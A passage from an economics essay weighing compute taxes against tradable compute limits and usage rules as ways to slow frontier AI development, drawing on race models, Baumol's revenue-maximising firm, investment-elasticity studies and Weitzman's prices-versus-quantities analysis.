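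A voluntary pledge would not hold in this model, because a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A tax has an advantage over a pledge because any company that speeds up must pay more. However, Gan's rule limits the share of compute that goes to research, and the model has no price for compute. The model therefore supports the claim that all the companies can slow down without changing their ranking, but it does not show how much a tax would slow them.

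In the same model, halving the research share delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because the companies' stock of compute keeps growing. By Gan's formula, a cut of a fifth would delay it to about 19.3 months. A tax could therefore reduce compute as the economists predict but delay arrival by little more than a month.

Developers also need compute for safety research, and a tax on all compute makes that dearer as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model rivals who divide their compute between performance and safety. They find that, among identical rivals, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if

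*θ* > *α* ÷ *β*.

Here *α* is the percentage gain in safety from one percent more safety compute, *β* is the percentage gain in performance from one percent more performance compute, and *θ* is the percentage loss of safety when performance rises by one percent. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the condition holds when *θ* exceeds 1. At a *θ* of 1.5, cutting both kinds of compute by a fifth improves each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 6 percent. At a *θ* of 0.5, the same cut worsens them by 5 percent. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models, but the tax helps if danger grows quickly with capability, as many people who favour slowing down believe.

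### Baumol's firm that wants sales

Economists have long studied companies that pursue something other than profit. In 1958 William Baumol proposed that the managers of large corporations try to maximise revenue, as long as profit stays above some minimum. He reasoned that managers' pay and responsibilities grow with the size of the company, while falling sales weaken its hold on the market and put off customers, retailers and suppliers of capital (Chirat, 2020, *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*).

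Such a firm responds to some charges that a profit-maximising firm ignores. The University of Toronto's *Examples and exercises on a profit-maximizing monopolist that sets a single price* include a monopolist that pays a fixed cost plus $100 for each unit it makes, and can sell *y* units at a price of 300 − 5*y* dollars each. Its profit is highest at 20 units. A fixed annual fee does not change how much it would gain or lose by making one more unit, so it still makes 20, unless the fee is so large that it does better to close.

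Now give the same business to managers who want revenue. Let the fixed cost be $500 and the minimum profit $1,000. They make 30 units, at which revenue peaks and profit is exactly $1,000. A fee of $320 would leave them only $680, so they cut output to 26 units and raise the price from $150 to $170, which brings profit back to $1,000. A tax of $10 on each unit affects both kinds of firm:

| Units produced | Profit maximiser | Revenue maximiser |
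|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 30 |
| Fixed fee of $320 | 20 | 26 |
| Tax of $10 per unit | 19 | 26.8 |

The revenue maximiser responds more to both charges. It starts out making more units than the profit maximiser, and it loses money on the last ten. It covers those losses with profit above the minimum, so when a tax uses up that profit, it can no longer afford all ten.

Gan, Yao and Li (2009), in *An Increase in Per Unit Cost*, prove that a per-unit tax always makes both revenue maximisers and profit maximisers cut output, but that which firm cuts more depends on the shape of costs and the minimum profit the revenue maximiser must earn. With straight-line demand and quadratic costs, the revenue maximiser cuts more. In another example, where the cost of an extra unit rises in steps, the profit maximiser cuts 4 units and the revenue maximiser cuts 0.97.

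A developer that wants the largest possible research programme, and has promised investors to keep its losses within a limit, resembles Baumol's firm. If it has $10 billion for compute and must pay a $1 billion annual licence fee, the fee cuts what it can buy from 5 billion chip-hours to 4.5 billion. A profit-seeking developer would either pay the same fee and buy as much compute as before, or leave the business. So a developer that does not seek profit can respond more to a tax than one that does, contrary to what the sceptics expect.

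This argument holds only if the managers have already reached the minimum profit or maximum loss allowed. If the monopoly's owners had asked for only $600, the managers would have paid the $320 fee from the profit above that minimum and still made 30 units. Baumol wrote that a firm can shift a higher cost onto its customers only if it has "a reserve of unclaimed profits" to draw on, and that it loses sales when it does so. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who discussed the idea with Baumol in letters, saw a contradiction in businessmen who pursued sales when they set prices but profit when they decided what to invest. Baumol conceded that neither goal could always come first and that the compromise "varies from firm to firm". The same is probably true of AI developers, since their founders talk about a mission but their finance departments sign the contracts for chips.

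### How businesses have responded to taxes on investment

Governments rarely tax investment to discourage it, so most of the evidence comes from tax breaks that make it cheaper. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) studies one of the largest, an American policy called bonus depreciation. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income over several years, and the bonus let them deduct much more of it in the first year. With a 50 percent bonus, a company that bought $1 million of computers could deduct $600,000 in the first year instead of $200,000. At a tax rate of 35 percent, that saved it $140,000 that year. The total deduction stayed the same, so the company would have saved that money in later years anyway, and getting it early was worth only about $20,000 to a patient investor.

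The bonus was worth more to industries that buy long-lasting equipment, because deductions for that equipment are normally spread over more years. Zwick and Mahon therefore compared those industries with others in the same years, using the tax returns of more than 120,000 companies. They estimate that the bonus raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010. They found no clear effect on buildings, most of which did not qualify, so it is less likely that some other change in those industries explains the result.

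Some companies responded much more strongly than others. The table shows roughly how much investment rose when the present value of the deductions rose by one cent per dollar invested.

| Type of company | Rise in investment |
|---|---|
| Small | 6.3 percent |
| Large | 3.2 percent |
| Little cash | 7.2 percent |
| Plenty of cash | 2.8 percent |
| Taxable income that year | 3.8 percent |
| No taxable income that year | about zero |

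Large companies and companies with plenty of cash responded less than half as strongly as some of the others, which counts against the economists' case because Google and Meta are very large and rich. Both groups still responded, though, and the response of Zwick and Mahon's largest companies fit the range from an earlier survey, which put the elasticity of investment with respect to the cost of using equipment between 0.5 and 1. If a frontier developer's elasticity were in that range, a tax that raised the price of compute by 25 percent would cut its purchases by 11 to 20 percent. This extrapolates a long way from the data, however, because Zwick and Mahon's top size group included companies with sales of only $1.8 billion, and Google sells far more than that.

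A loss-making AI developer might still respond to a compute tax, even though companies without taxable income showed no response to the deduction. A deduction does not immediately help a company that owes no tax, but a compute tax would be due at once, whether or not the developer made a profit. The companies Zwick and Mahon studied responded most to money they would gain or lose immediately. The strong response of companies with little cash also fits the formula for a fixed budget, though companies may simply respond more when a tax change arrives as they are deciding whether to replace their equipment.

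Research spending also responds to cost, but slowly. In a 2002 study of research tax credits in nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997, Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen estimated that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 1 percent at first and by nearly 10 percent in the long run. If developers responded similarly to a rise in cost, a tax that made compute 25 percent more expensive would cut their purchases by about 2 percent at first and by nearly 20 percent eventually. Officials who judged the tax after its first year would think it had failed. The full effect may also come too late if the most dangerous frontier AI systems arrive within a few years.

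Opponents of AI taxes often warn that the taxes would discourage investment, and Faivre and Cen list this among the pitfalls. The warning assumes that developers respond to cost, and lower investment is the purpose of a tax meant to slow frontier development. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies could move data centres and model training to places with lower taxes. Compute would then fall in the country with the tax and rise elsewhere, and a study of the first country alone would exaggerate how much the tax had slowed developers.

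## The view that paying and carrying on can be the right outcome

If a hospital pays a carbon tax on the electricity for its scanners and goes on scanning patients, the tax has still worked, because the scans are worth more than the electricity and the pollution together. Some economists would say the same of a frontier developer that pays a tax equal to the full marginal harm of its compute and carries on. On this view, the tax should remove only the chip-hours that are worth less than the resources they use and the harm they do, so the total number removed is the wrong measure of its success.

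### Why a weak response does not call for a higher rate

With a $0.50 tax that covers the full harm, the developer with an elasticity of 0.5 still buys 89.4 million chip-hours a month. If a disappointed legislature then raises the tax to $8, the price reaches $10 and purchases halve to 44.7 million. The hours the developer gives up after the increase were worth $224 million a month to it, while the chips and the harm together cost $112 million. The higher tax therefore destroys $112 million of value every month.

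The same reasoning applies to the developer that needs 5 billion chip-hours to reach a goal worth $100 billion and ignores any tax below $18 an hour. A government that charges the true harm does not need to know the $18 threshold. If the harm is $0.50 an hour, the project costs $12.5 billion including the harm and should go ahead. If the harm is $19 an hour, the project costs $105 billion, and a $19 tax stops it.

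Elasticity matters when a tax is meant to raise money. *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* (Farhi and Gabaix, 2020) compares two standard rules. A corrective tax should equal the harm, whatever the elasticity. A small tax for revenue should be inversely proportional to the elasticity, so a good with half the elasticity bears twice the rate. The need for revenue could therefore give a finance ministry a reason to tax an unresponsive developer heavily.

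The corrective rate should also cover only the harm that the developer does not already count. Suppose a cautious developer values a chip-hour at $2.70, subtracts $0.50 for the danger to others, and buys the hour because $2.20 is still more than the $2 price. A $0.50 tax would make it count the danger twice and give up an hour that was worth buying. This could matter for a company like Anthropic, whose chief executive talks openly about catastrophe, if that worry affects how many chip-hours it buys.

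### What the money could buy

A developer that buys 100 million chip-hours a month despite a tax of $0.50 per chip-hour pays $600 million a year. The revenue could support AI oversight, which Faivre and Cen describe as short of funds and unable to compete with private companies for experts. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes a tax on automation and suggests spending the revenue on retraining. This would help displaced workers find new jobs, which would reduce the harm from automation and therefore the right tax rate. Spending the revenue on safety research could likewise reduce frontier risk and the tax rate needed to address it, if the research worked.

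The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much such spending might be worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

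*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by one percent, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. With cautious values of *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1 percent and *v* = 180, the right side is 1.8 percent.

Jones's full model gives a much larger figure. It assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent, even though the calculation gives future generations no weight. In 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the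 simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

One percent of American output is about $290 billion a year, nearly 500 times what the developer in the example pays. A tax at this rate could therefore fund only a small part of the programme that Jones's figures support. The figures also depend on a guess about how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured. And a government could pay for the research out of income tax, so the case for spending does not by itself show that developers should pay. Jones ends with the open question of whether to tax AI chips to fund safety research.

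### Gains that come out of rivals' pockets

What a developer will pay measures a benefit to society only if nobody else loses what the developer gains. Suppose one more chip-hour is worth $5.50 to a developer, but $3 of that is a better chance of beating its rivals, who lose $3 between them. The hour creates only $2.50 of new value. It costs $2 for the chip and does $1 of harm, so society loses 50 cents. A tax of $1 does not prevent this, because the developer gladly pays $3 for something worth $5.50 to it. The correct rate is

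$1 of harm + $3 taken from rivals = $4 an hour.

At the new price of $6, the developer gives up the hour. It would still buy an hour worth $6.50, of which $3 was again taken from rivals. That would be the right outcome, because the hour would create $3.50 of new value at a cost of $3.

If the developers care only about rank, no tax rate is high enough to end the race. In Tullock's contest for a fixed prize of $40 billion, any increase in one developer's expected winnings comes out of the other's, so the race creates nothing new. A tax makes both buy fewer hours, but each hour they still buy then wins a larger share of the prize. Even at $6 an hour, each developer buys 1.67 billion hours.

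Gan's model of a three-company race suggests how large these gains might be. In the model, a racing company would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Impatience for the payoff accounts for 0.25 points of this, the hazard that each company imposes on its rivals for 0.5, and the chance of taking the prize from rivals for the other 7.5. A tax on the harm from its research would make each company count the whole hazard it creates, which would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent. A common rule would reduce it to 6 percent because it also removes the reward for getting ahead.

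These proportions are much less certain than they look. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their compute into research, so the 7.5 points are what was left over after that choice, not a measurement. The model also counts only what the companies would lose in a catastrophe. A tax that covered everyone else's losses too would reduce the risk further than Gan's 33 percent.

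Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why fear of a disaster may not restrain rivals who would all suffer from it. If a competitor will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a developer cannot protect itself by waiting, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision. A charge that only the deploying developer pays still does. In Tan's two-player model, a liability of twice what each player would lose is enough to end reckless deployment. Making the winner share the prize would also help, because it leaves less to take from the loser.

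A developer with a mission could reply that its lead does benefit society, because it is more careful than its rivals. If so, part of the $3 is a real gain and a $4 tax is too high for this developer. But its rivals may believe the same about themselves, and they cannot all be right. To give the most careful developer a lower rate, the government would have to decide which one that is.

### Developers who misjudge the risk

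A developer may also carry on because it underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. Each person who uses its AI system harms everybody else slightly, for example by spreading false information, but nobody knows how much. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm. In the second period, it releases the system or withdraws it.

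Waiting to charge the developer for the damage it actually did works only if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2, and society expects it to cause $0.50 of harm while the developer expects $0.10. The developer then expects a bill of only $0.10, so it buys an hour worth $2.20, on which society expects to lose $0.30. A developer that is certain its system is harmless expects no bill.

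Charging society's estimate in advance removes much of the problem, because the developer owes $0.50 whatever it believes. A compute tax works in this way. In the model, however, an optimistic developer still tests on too many people. It expects the test to go well and a profitable release to follow, so it puts a higher value on the information. The number of people it tests is

*κ* × (*α* × *Λ* × *N* ÷ *κ*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *α*)),

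up to a maximum of *κ*, the size at which a test is certain to reveal the harm. *N* is the population and *α* measures how quickly the odds of learning something improve with size. *Λ* is the expected gain per person from a well-informed release, divided by the cost of testing one more person.

Suppose *α* is 0.5, *κ* is 1 million and the best test for society has 40,000 people. A developer that values the information one and a half times as highly as society does tests 90,000 people, and one that values it twice as highly tests 160,000. A tax that raises the cost of each test user by half brings the less optimistic developer down to 40,000 but the other only to 71,000. A separate rate for each would solve this, but the government cannot see what developers believe, and they have a reason to feign pessimism because the correct tax is lower for a pessimist.

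Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose direct control in two stages. The regulator first approves a full release or sets a maximum size for the test. Once the results are in, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. A maximum of 40,000 people works for both developers because both want to test more than that. It also works when a developer cannot pay for damage beyond its revenue, a limitation that weakens both kinds of tax. A tax could copy the policy by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved choice, but that would in effect be a prohibition.

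The result depends on assuming that society's beliefs are right. If the developer understands its system better than the regulator does, the same policy will block useful releases. The model also assumes that a small test does little harm and that withdrawing the system ends the harm. Those assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that spreads falsehoods, but much less so for a system that could escape human control during training, before any public test begins. For frontier risk, the model is a stronger argument against waiting until damage occurs to charge for it than against taxing compute in advance.

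### A tax that buyers fail to notice

Shoppers often overlook a sales tax that does not appear on the price tag. Farhi and Gabaix work out the right corrective tax for buyers who notice only a fraction *m* of it. If a good costs *c* and the tax is *t*, such buyers act as if the price were *c* + *m* × *t*. To make them act on the full cost *c* + *h*, where *h* is the marginal harm, the government needs *m* × *t* = *h*, and so

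*t* = *h* ÷ *m*.

If everyone noticed a quarter of the tax, the right tax on $0.50 of harm would be $2. Farhi and Gabaix illustrate the formula with an online experiment on sales taxes by Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones, in which participants noticed a quarter of the tax on average. But some participants noticed much more than others, and a high tax drives attentive buyers away from purchases worth making. The best single tax is therefore only 1.3 times the harm, or $0.65.

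A developer that doesn't cut its purchases in response to a $0.50 tax may be paying little attention to the tax, or may be willing to pay it. Purchase records can look identical in both cases, but raising the listed price by the same amount would distinguish them. Inattentive buyers respond to the listed price but not to the tax, while willing payers respond to neither. Raising the tax to $5 would make sense if the developer noticed only a tenth of it. But a frontier developer's accountants would certainly notice a tax that raised the price of its main input by a quarter. Its *m* is therefore close to 1, and the right rate stays at $0.50, plus anything the developer takes from rivals.

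The formula is better suited to a case where a government repays part of the tax. If it repaid half the tax on each chip-hour, the developer would bear only the other half, and the rate would have to double to have the same effect. Private investors who repay the tax are spending their own money, so their willingness to pay counts as a benefit to society in the same way as the developer's, unless they hope to gain a monopoly at other people's expense.

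### When nobody is left to compensate

The argument for letting a developer pay and carry on is that if its gains exceed everyone else's losses, it could compensate them and still come out ahead. But no payment can compensate the victims of an extinction, and they did not agree to the risk. Faivre and Cen accept that taxation may be poorly suited to some violations of people's rights, such as discrimination. It seems at least as poorly suited to exposing people to lethal danger without their consent.

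A defender can answer that a corrective tax acts before the harm and does not have to compensate anyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise describes insurance premiums against existential risks as "effectively a Pigouvian tax" on dangerous work. Liability is worth little if the disaster bankrupts the developer or leaves no court to enforce the judgment, and a tax paid in advance avoids that weakness. Tan thinks liability would still deter, because a developer cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

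The larger difficulty for the defender is the size of the tax. The earlier rate of $0.50 assumed a loss of $10 trillion. If the catastrophe instead killed all 340 million Americans, and each life were valued at $10 million, the same chance of 1 in 20,000 per billion chip-hours would give a tax of $170 per chip-hour. The developer with the $100 billion goal gives up at $18. Its project can be defended as efficient only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 190,000 per billion chip-hours, even counting only American deaths.

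However, money values for small risks of death may not apply to the death of everyone. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth from AI. They should accept 33 percent if each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, but 2 percent or less if extra consumption loses its value more quickly, because people who are already well off gain more from extra years of life than from another television. If AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people should accept about 25 percent. Jones reasons that dying of cancer is no different from being killed by AI, so only the total risk of death matters.

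This is a better argument for carrying on than the fact that the developer has paid a tax, because it weighs lives saved against lives at risk. But the acceptable risk ranges from 2 percent to 33 percent depending on assumptions that reasonable people dispute, and a developer that pays the tax and carries on decides for everyone which risk to accept. A government can raise a tax on an ordinary pollutant if the first damage shows that the rate was too low, but it cannot correct the rate after human extinction, which is one reason some people would rather limit compute directly.

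## The view that limits on quantity should replace prices

A tax sets the price of compute and lets developers decide how much to buy, while a limit sets the amount and lets the market determine the price. A tax is a risky way to slow frontier development by a definite amount, because its effect depends on a price elasticity that nobody knows. Some people would rather fix the number of chip-hours by law, much as some sports leagues have switched from taxing clubs' spending to limiting it.

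Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the standard economic work on this choice, gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Ordering airlines and the armed forces to supply them would be wasteful, because some could do it far more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight and seeing how many planes came would still be worse, because too few would be disastrous and extra ones useless.

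### What a limit does to the price

Suppose several developers together buy 100 million chip-hours a month at $2 each, and a government wants them to buy 80 million. It issues 80 million permits a month, each good for one chip-hour, and lets developers trade them. Developers want more hours than the permits allow, so they bid against each other, and the permit price rises until they have given up their 20 million least valuable hours. With a constant elasticity *e*, that happens at a permit price of

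$2 × (100 ÷ 80)^(1 ÷ *e*) − $2.

The table compares this limit with a tax of $0.50 an hour.

| Price elasticity | Chip-hours with the tax | Chip-hours with the limit | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | 80 million | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | 89.4 million | 80 million | $1.13 |
| 0.1 | 97.8 million | 80 million | $16.63 |

At an elasticity of 0, no price would bring demand down to 80 million hours. The developers would bid until their money ran out, but would still get only 80 million hours.

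Unlike a tax, a limit therefore still works when developers have soft budget constraints. If investors cover the whole tax, the developer buys as much compute as before. Under a limit, the investors' money only pushes up the permit price, because the number of permits is fixed.

Trading also moves permits to the developers that value them most. A developer whose last chip-hour is worth $2.30 can gain by selling that hour's permit to another that would get $5 from using it. If each developer had a fixed quota it couldn't trade, the first would use the hour itself, and the extra $2.70 of value would be lost.

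But trading could increase the danger if it let one developer buy up permits for a very large training run. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, concludes that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the limited goods are not perfect substitutes. If the danger depends on the industry's total compute, an hour of compute at one developer is a perfect substitute for an hour at another, and trading does no harm. If it depends mostly on the size of each developer's largest run, the government would do better to limit each run directly.

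### Weitzman's test

Officials have to choose a tax or a limit before they know exactly how much developers value compute. Weitzman worked out which choice does less damage when they guess wrong. Let *s* be the slope of the developers' marginal value, meaning how quickly the value of one more chip-hour falls as they buy more. Let *h* be the slope of marginal harm, meaning how quickly the harm from one more chip-hour rises. Let *v* be the variance of the uncertainty about what developers will pay. If officials set both the tax and the limit as well as their information allows, the expected advantage of the tax is

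*v*(*s* − *h*) ÷ (2*s*²).

A negative result means that the limit is better.

To see where this comes from, suppose developers are equally likely to value every chip-hour at $2 more or $2 less than officials expected. The variance *v* is then 2², or 4. Suppose also that each additional billion chip-hours raises marginal harm by $6 and lowers marginal value by $2, so *h* is 6 and *s* is 2.

If each hour proves to be worth $2 more than expected, developers should buy more hours until falling value and rising harm together offset the extra $2. That happens after 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 0.25 billion, additional hours. A fixed tax doesn't rise with the harm, so developers keep buying until falling value alone offsets the $2, which takes 1 billion additional hours. Under a limit they buy no additional hours. The tax therefore leads to 0.75 billion hours too many, and the limit to 0.25 billion too few.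 The loss in either case is half of (*s* + *h*) times the square of the error, and it is the same if the hours prove to be worth $2 less. The table repeats the calculation for *s* = 10.

| | *s* = 2 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best change in purchases | +0.25 billion | +0.125 billion |
| Change under the tax | +1 billion | +0.2 billion |
| Change under the limit | none | none |
| Loss under the tax | $2.25 billion | $0.045 billion |
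| Loss under the limit | $0.25 billion | $0.125 billion |
| Advantage of the tax | −$2 billion | +$0.08 billion |

Developers with the steeper slope are less sensitive to price. A price rise of $1 cuts their purchases by 0.1 billion hours, compared with 0.5 billion when *s* is 2. The tax still does slightly better than a limit with these developers. They hardly respond to a mistaken price, so the tax produces almost the amount of compute that officials planned. If *s* rises to 50, the tax's advantage shrinks to $35 million, because the two policies then lead to nearly the same amount of compute. Weitzman thought that considerations outside the formula should decide such cases.

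Steeply rising harm favours limits. In the original chip-hour example, every hour did the same $0.50 of harm, so *h* was 0 and a tax would always do better. Weitzman's example of a steep slope is pollution around the level that makes a river unfit for swimming. There may be a similar level of compute beyond which developers are likely to lose control of what they train, and a government that cannot undo the harm would want to be sure of staying below it. But one month's compute adds only a little to what developers already know about building powerful AI systems, so the danger may be almost the same whether they use 80 million hours this month or 90 million. That would make *h* small over a month even if it is large over several years.

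The test assumes that officials set the tax high enough. When *s* is 10, cutting purchases by a billion hours requires a tax of $10 an hour, five times the price of a chip-hour. A legislature willing to charge only $0.50 would cut purchases by 50 million hours. But a limit that cut purchases by a billion hours would lead to a permit price of $10, so developers would have just as much reason to complain.

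### When nobody knows how developers will respond

In a footnote, Weitzman shows that uncertainty about the slope itself strengthens the case for limits. Suppose the expected response to price is the same as when *s* is 10, but officials think developers are equally likely to ignore prices altogether or to respond twice as strongly. The tax's $80 million advantage then becomes a $40 million disadvantage. Officials therefore have a stronger reason to choose a limit when they don't know how developers will respond than when they are confident that developers won't respond.

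A second complication, which seems especially likely with AI, is that a new discovery could make each chip-hour both more valuable to developers and more dangerous to everyone else. With a fixed tax, developers would then buy more compute just when they should be buying less. If the value and harm per hour always rise or fall together by $2, the tax in the example with *s* = 10 does $320 million worse than the limit. A correlation above 0.2 between value and harm is enough to make the limit better.

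Weitzman's basic formula treats developers as a single buyer. If there are five developers and their valuations shift independently, officials' errors partly cancel out, which strengthens the case for a tax. In the example with *s* = 2, the tax is $2 billion worse than a limit with a single buyer, but $0.4 billion better than separate quotas with five. Tradable permits would do $0.4 billion better than the tax, because they hold the total fixed while letting each hour go to the developer that values it most. Frontier developers buy similar chips and read each other's papers, so their valuations probably do not shift independently.

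An American government also has to choose between a tax and a limit on quantity without controlling what China does. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) considers governments that act strategically while their pollution crosses borders. He finds that each government's best choice still depends on the slopes of its own marginal value and marginal harm, provided that uncertainties are independent across jurisdictions. That condition is doubtful for AI, since a discovery in one country soon affects developers in others.

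### Three companies under a common rule

Weitzman's test leaves out the race between developers. In Gan's November 2026 model of three companies, a common rule on how they use their compute lengthens that race from 18 months to 69. Each company's compute doubles every six months. While racing, a company uses 50 percent of its compute for research that makes its AI systems more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Better AI systems speed up the research, so by the end of the race the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. But adding compute has diminishing returns, so a company needs four times as much to double its pace.

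Half of the danger in the model comes from having a capable AI system in use, and grows every month. The other half comes from each step up in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both. Delay therefore lets researchers learn more before each step, but also exposes everyone to the existing systems for longer. Gan took the 18-month race and its 75 percent risk of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as an illustration.

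The common rule cuts the share of compute that goes to capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, which is almost a ban. If governments would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best rule allows 7.7 percent, the race takes 30 months and the risk of catastrophe is 47 percent. That rule still cuts research compute by 85 percent. With an original price of $2 per chip-hour, a government would need a tax of about $11 per research chip-hour to get the same cut if the price elasticity of demand were 1, and about $82 if it were 0.5.

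If one company alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three companies.

How much of the problem comes from the race itself depends on how dangerous Gan assumes the work to be. In the model, companies race partly to win the prize and partly because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. At a 75 percent risk, removing the reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39 percent if the companies already count all the danger they create, for an average of 65 percent. At a 25 percent risk, the average falls to 44 percent, and the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent.

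If the risk is below about 12 percent, Gan can no longer explain the race by the prize at all. A month's delay then adds so little safety that the companies would put more than half of their compute into research even if they gained nothing from speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that threshold. Gan replies that the model should use a higher figure because it assumes a full-speed race and the surveys do not.

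The calculation also fails if the race would take less than about 13 months. No strength of competition then makes companies choose a 50 percent research share, because each extra month of exposure is too dangerous. If Gan keeps the strength of competition from the original case, the companies still race, putting 95 percent of their compute into research and finishing even sooner.

A government cannot tell from these results whether a limit would work better than a tax. The model leaves running costs and customer revenue out of a company's payoff, so doubling the price of compute would change nothing in the model. Gan also puts no dollar value on the prize, so nobody can work out what tax would have the same effect as the rule.

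### Proposals for limiting compute

The most prominent American agreement of 2026 does not limit how fast companies develop AI. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

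The audits could still reduce risk by making companies take more care. In Gan's model, if all three companies put 25 percent of their compute into safety research instead of 5 percent, the risk falls from 75 percent to 54 percent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the greater safety by putting all their remaining compute into capability research.

Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for training runs that a regulator considers high-stakes. The regulator would set the total number of permits for each period, and the number each developer needed would depend on its compute and a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would inform the multiplier, and a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If permits cost $10 per risk-adjusted chip-hour, a careful developer with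 a multiplier of 0.8 would need $8 billion in permits for a run of a billion chip-hours, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need $15 billion. The careless developer could save up to $7 billion on permits by improving its safeguards.

The multiplier can weaken the limit if the regulator doesn't adjust the total number of permits. With 80 million permits and a multiplier of 0.8 for everyone, developers could use 100 million chip-hours, as many as the developers in the earlier example bought before there was a limit. Christoph also warns that developers might split their training into pieces small enough to escape the rules.

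The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies permits on a much larger scale. It recommends that governments handle advanced AI by following Plan A, a scenario in which decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries let their total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan describes a later stage in which countries use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. The proceeds fund a dividend for citizens, most of whom no longer have jobs.

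These limits would still allow enormous growth. The American limit in 2032 is 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer who quotes these figures in *Plan A by AI 2040* would expect a higher permit price, given the plan's other assumptions, and thinks the limit on robots would slow economic growth considerably. Such disagreement is unavoidable because a limit fixes the quantity but leaves the cost uncertain.

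A third proposal would let developers keep all their compute but restrict what they do with it, as Gan's common rule does. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job, along with who started it, the chips it used and the data involved. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent.

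The chips would still earn money, which should make the change easier for investors to accept than a limit on total compute. But the compute allowed for capability research would grow with the company's total. If that total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 20 percent of it will exceed what 66 percent was at the start after about ten months. Capability research would get less than a third of the compute it would have without the rule, but with the diminishing returns Gan assumes, it would still run at about 55 percent of the pace.

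### Objections to limits

Limiting compute requires the same difficult measurements as a corrective tax. The government has to count chip-hours either way, and it has to know how harm rises with compute to choose a sensible total. Weitzman argues that setting the right quantity takes exactly the same information as setting the right price. If nobody knows the harm, a limit of 80 million hours is as much a guess as a tax of $0.50, even though the limit looks more definite.

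A rule about how compute is used needs even more information, because an auditor has to know what each job is for. Dean and Larsen admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, and they count any work that helps both safety and capabilities as capability research. They also think companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for instance by mislabelling jobs or using outside computers. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, the error would be a hundred times the share that Gan's strictest rule allows.

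Limits raise no money unless the government sells the permits. At an elasticity of 1, selling 80 million permits at $0.50 brings in $40 million a month, the same as the tax. At an elasticity of 0.1, the permits are worth $1.33 billion a month, and if the government gives them away, the developers keep that value. According to *AI Cap-and-Trade*, the carbon markets of the European Union, China, California and South Korea give permits away, partly to stop companies from moving to places with weaker rules.

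The method of giving away allowances matters too. Under grandfathering, a company receives allowances for a fraction of its past use, so a developer that expects such a rule has a reason to buy more compute before the rule starts. Under benchmarking, the most common method, a company receives allowances in proportion to its output. That rewards efficiency but lets the total grow as companies produce more, which would defeat a limit meant to slow frontier development.

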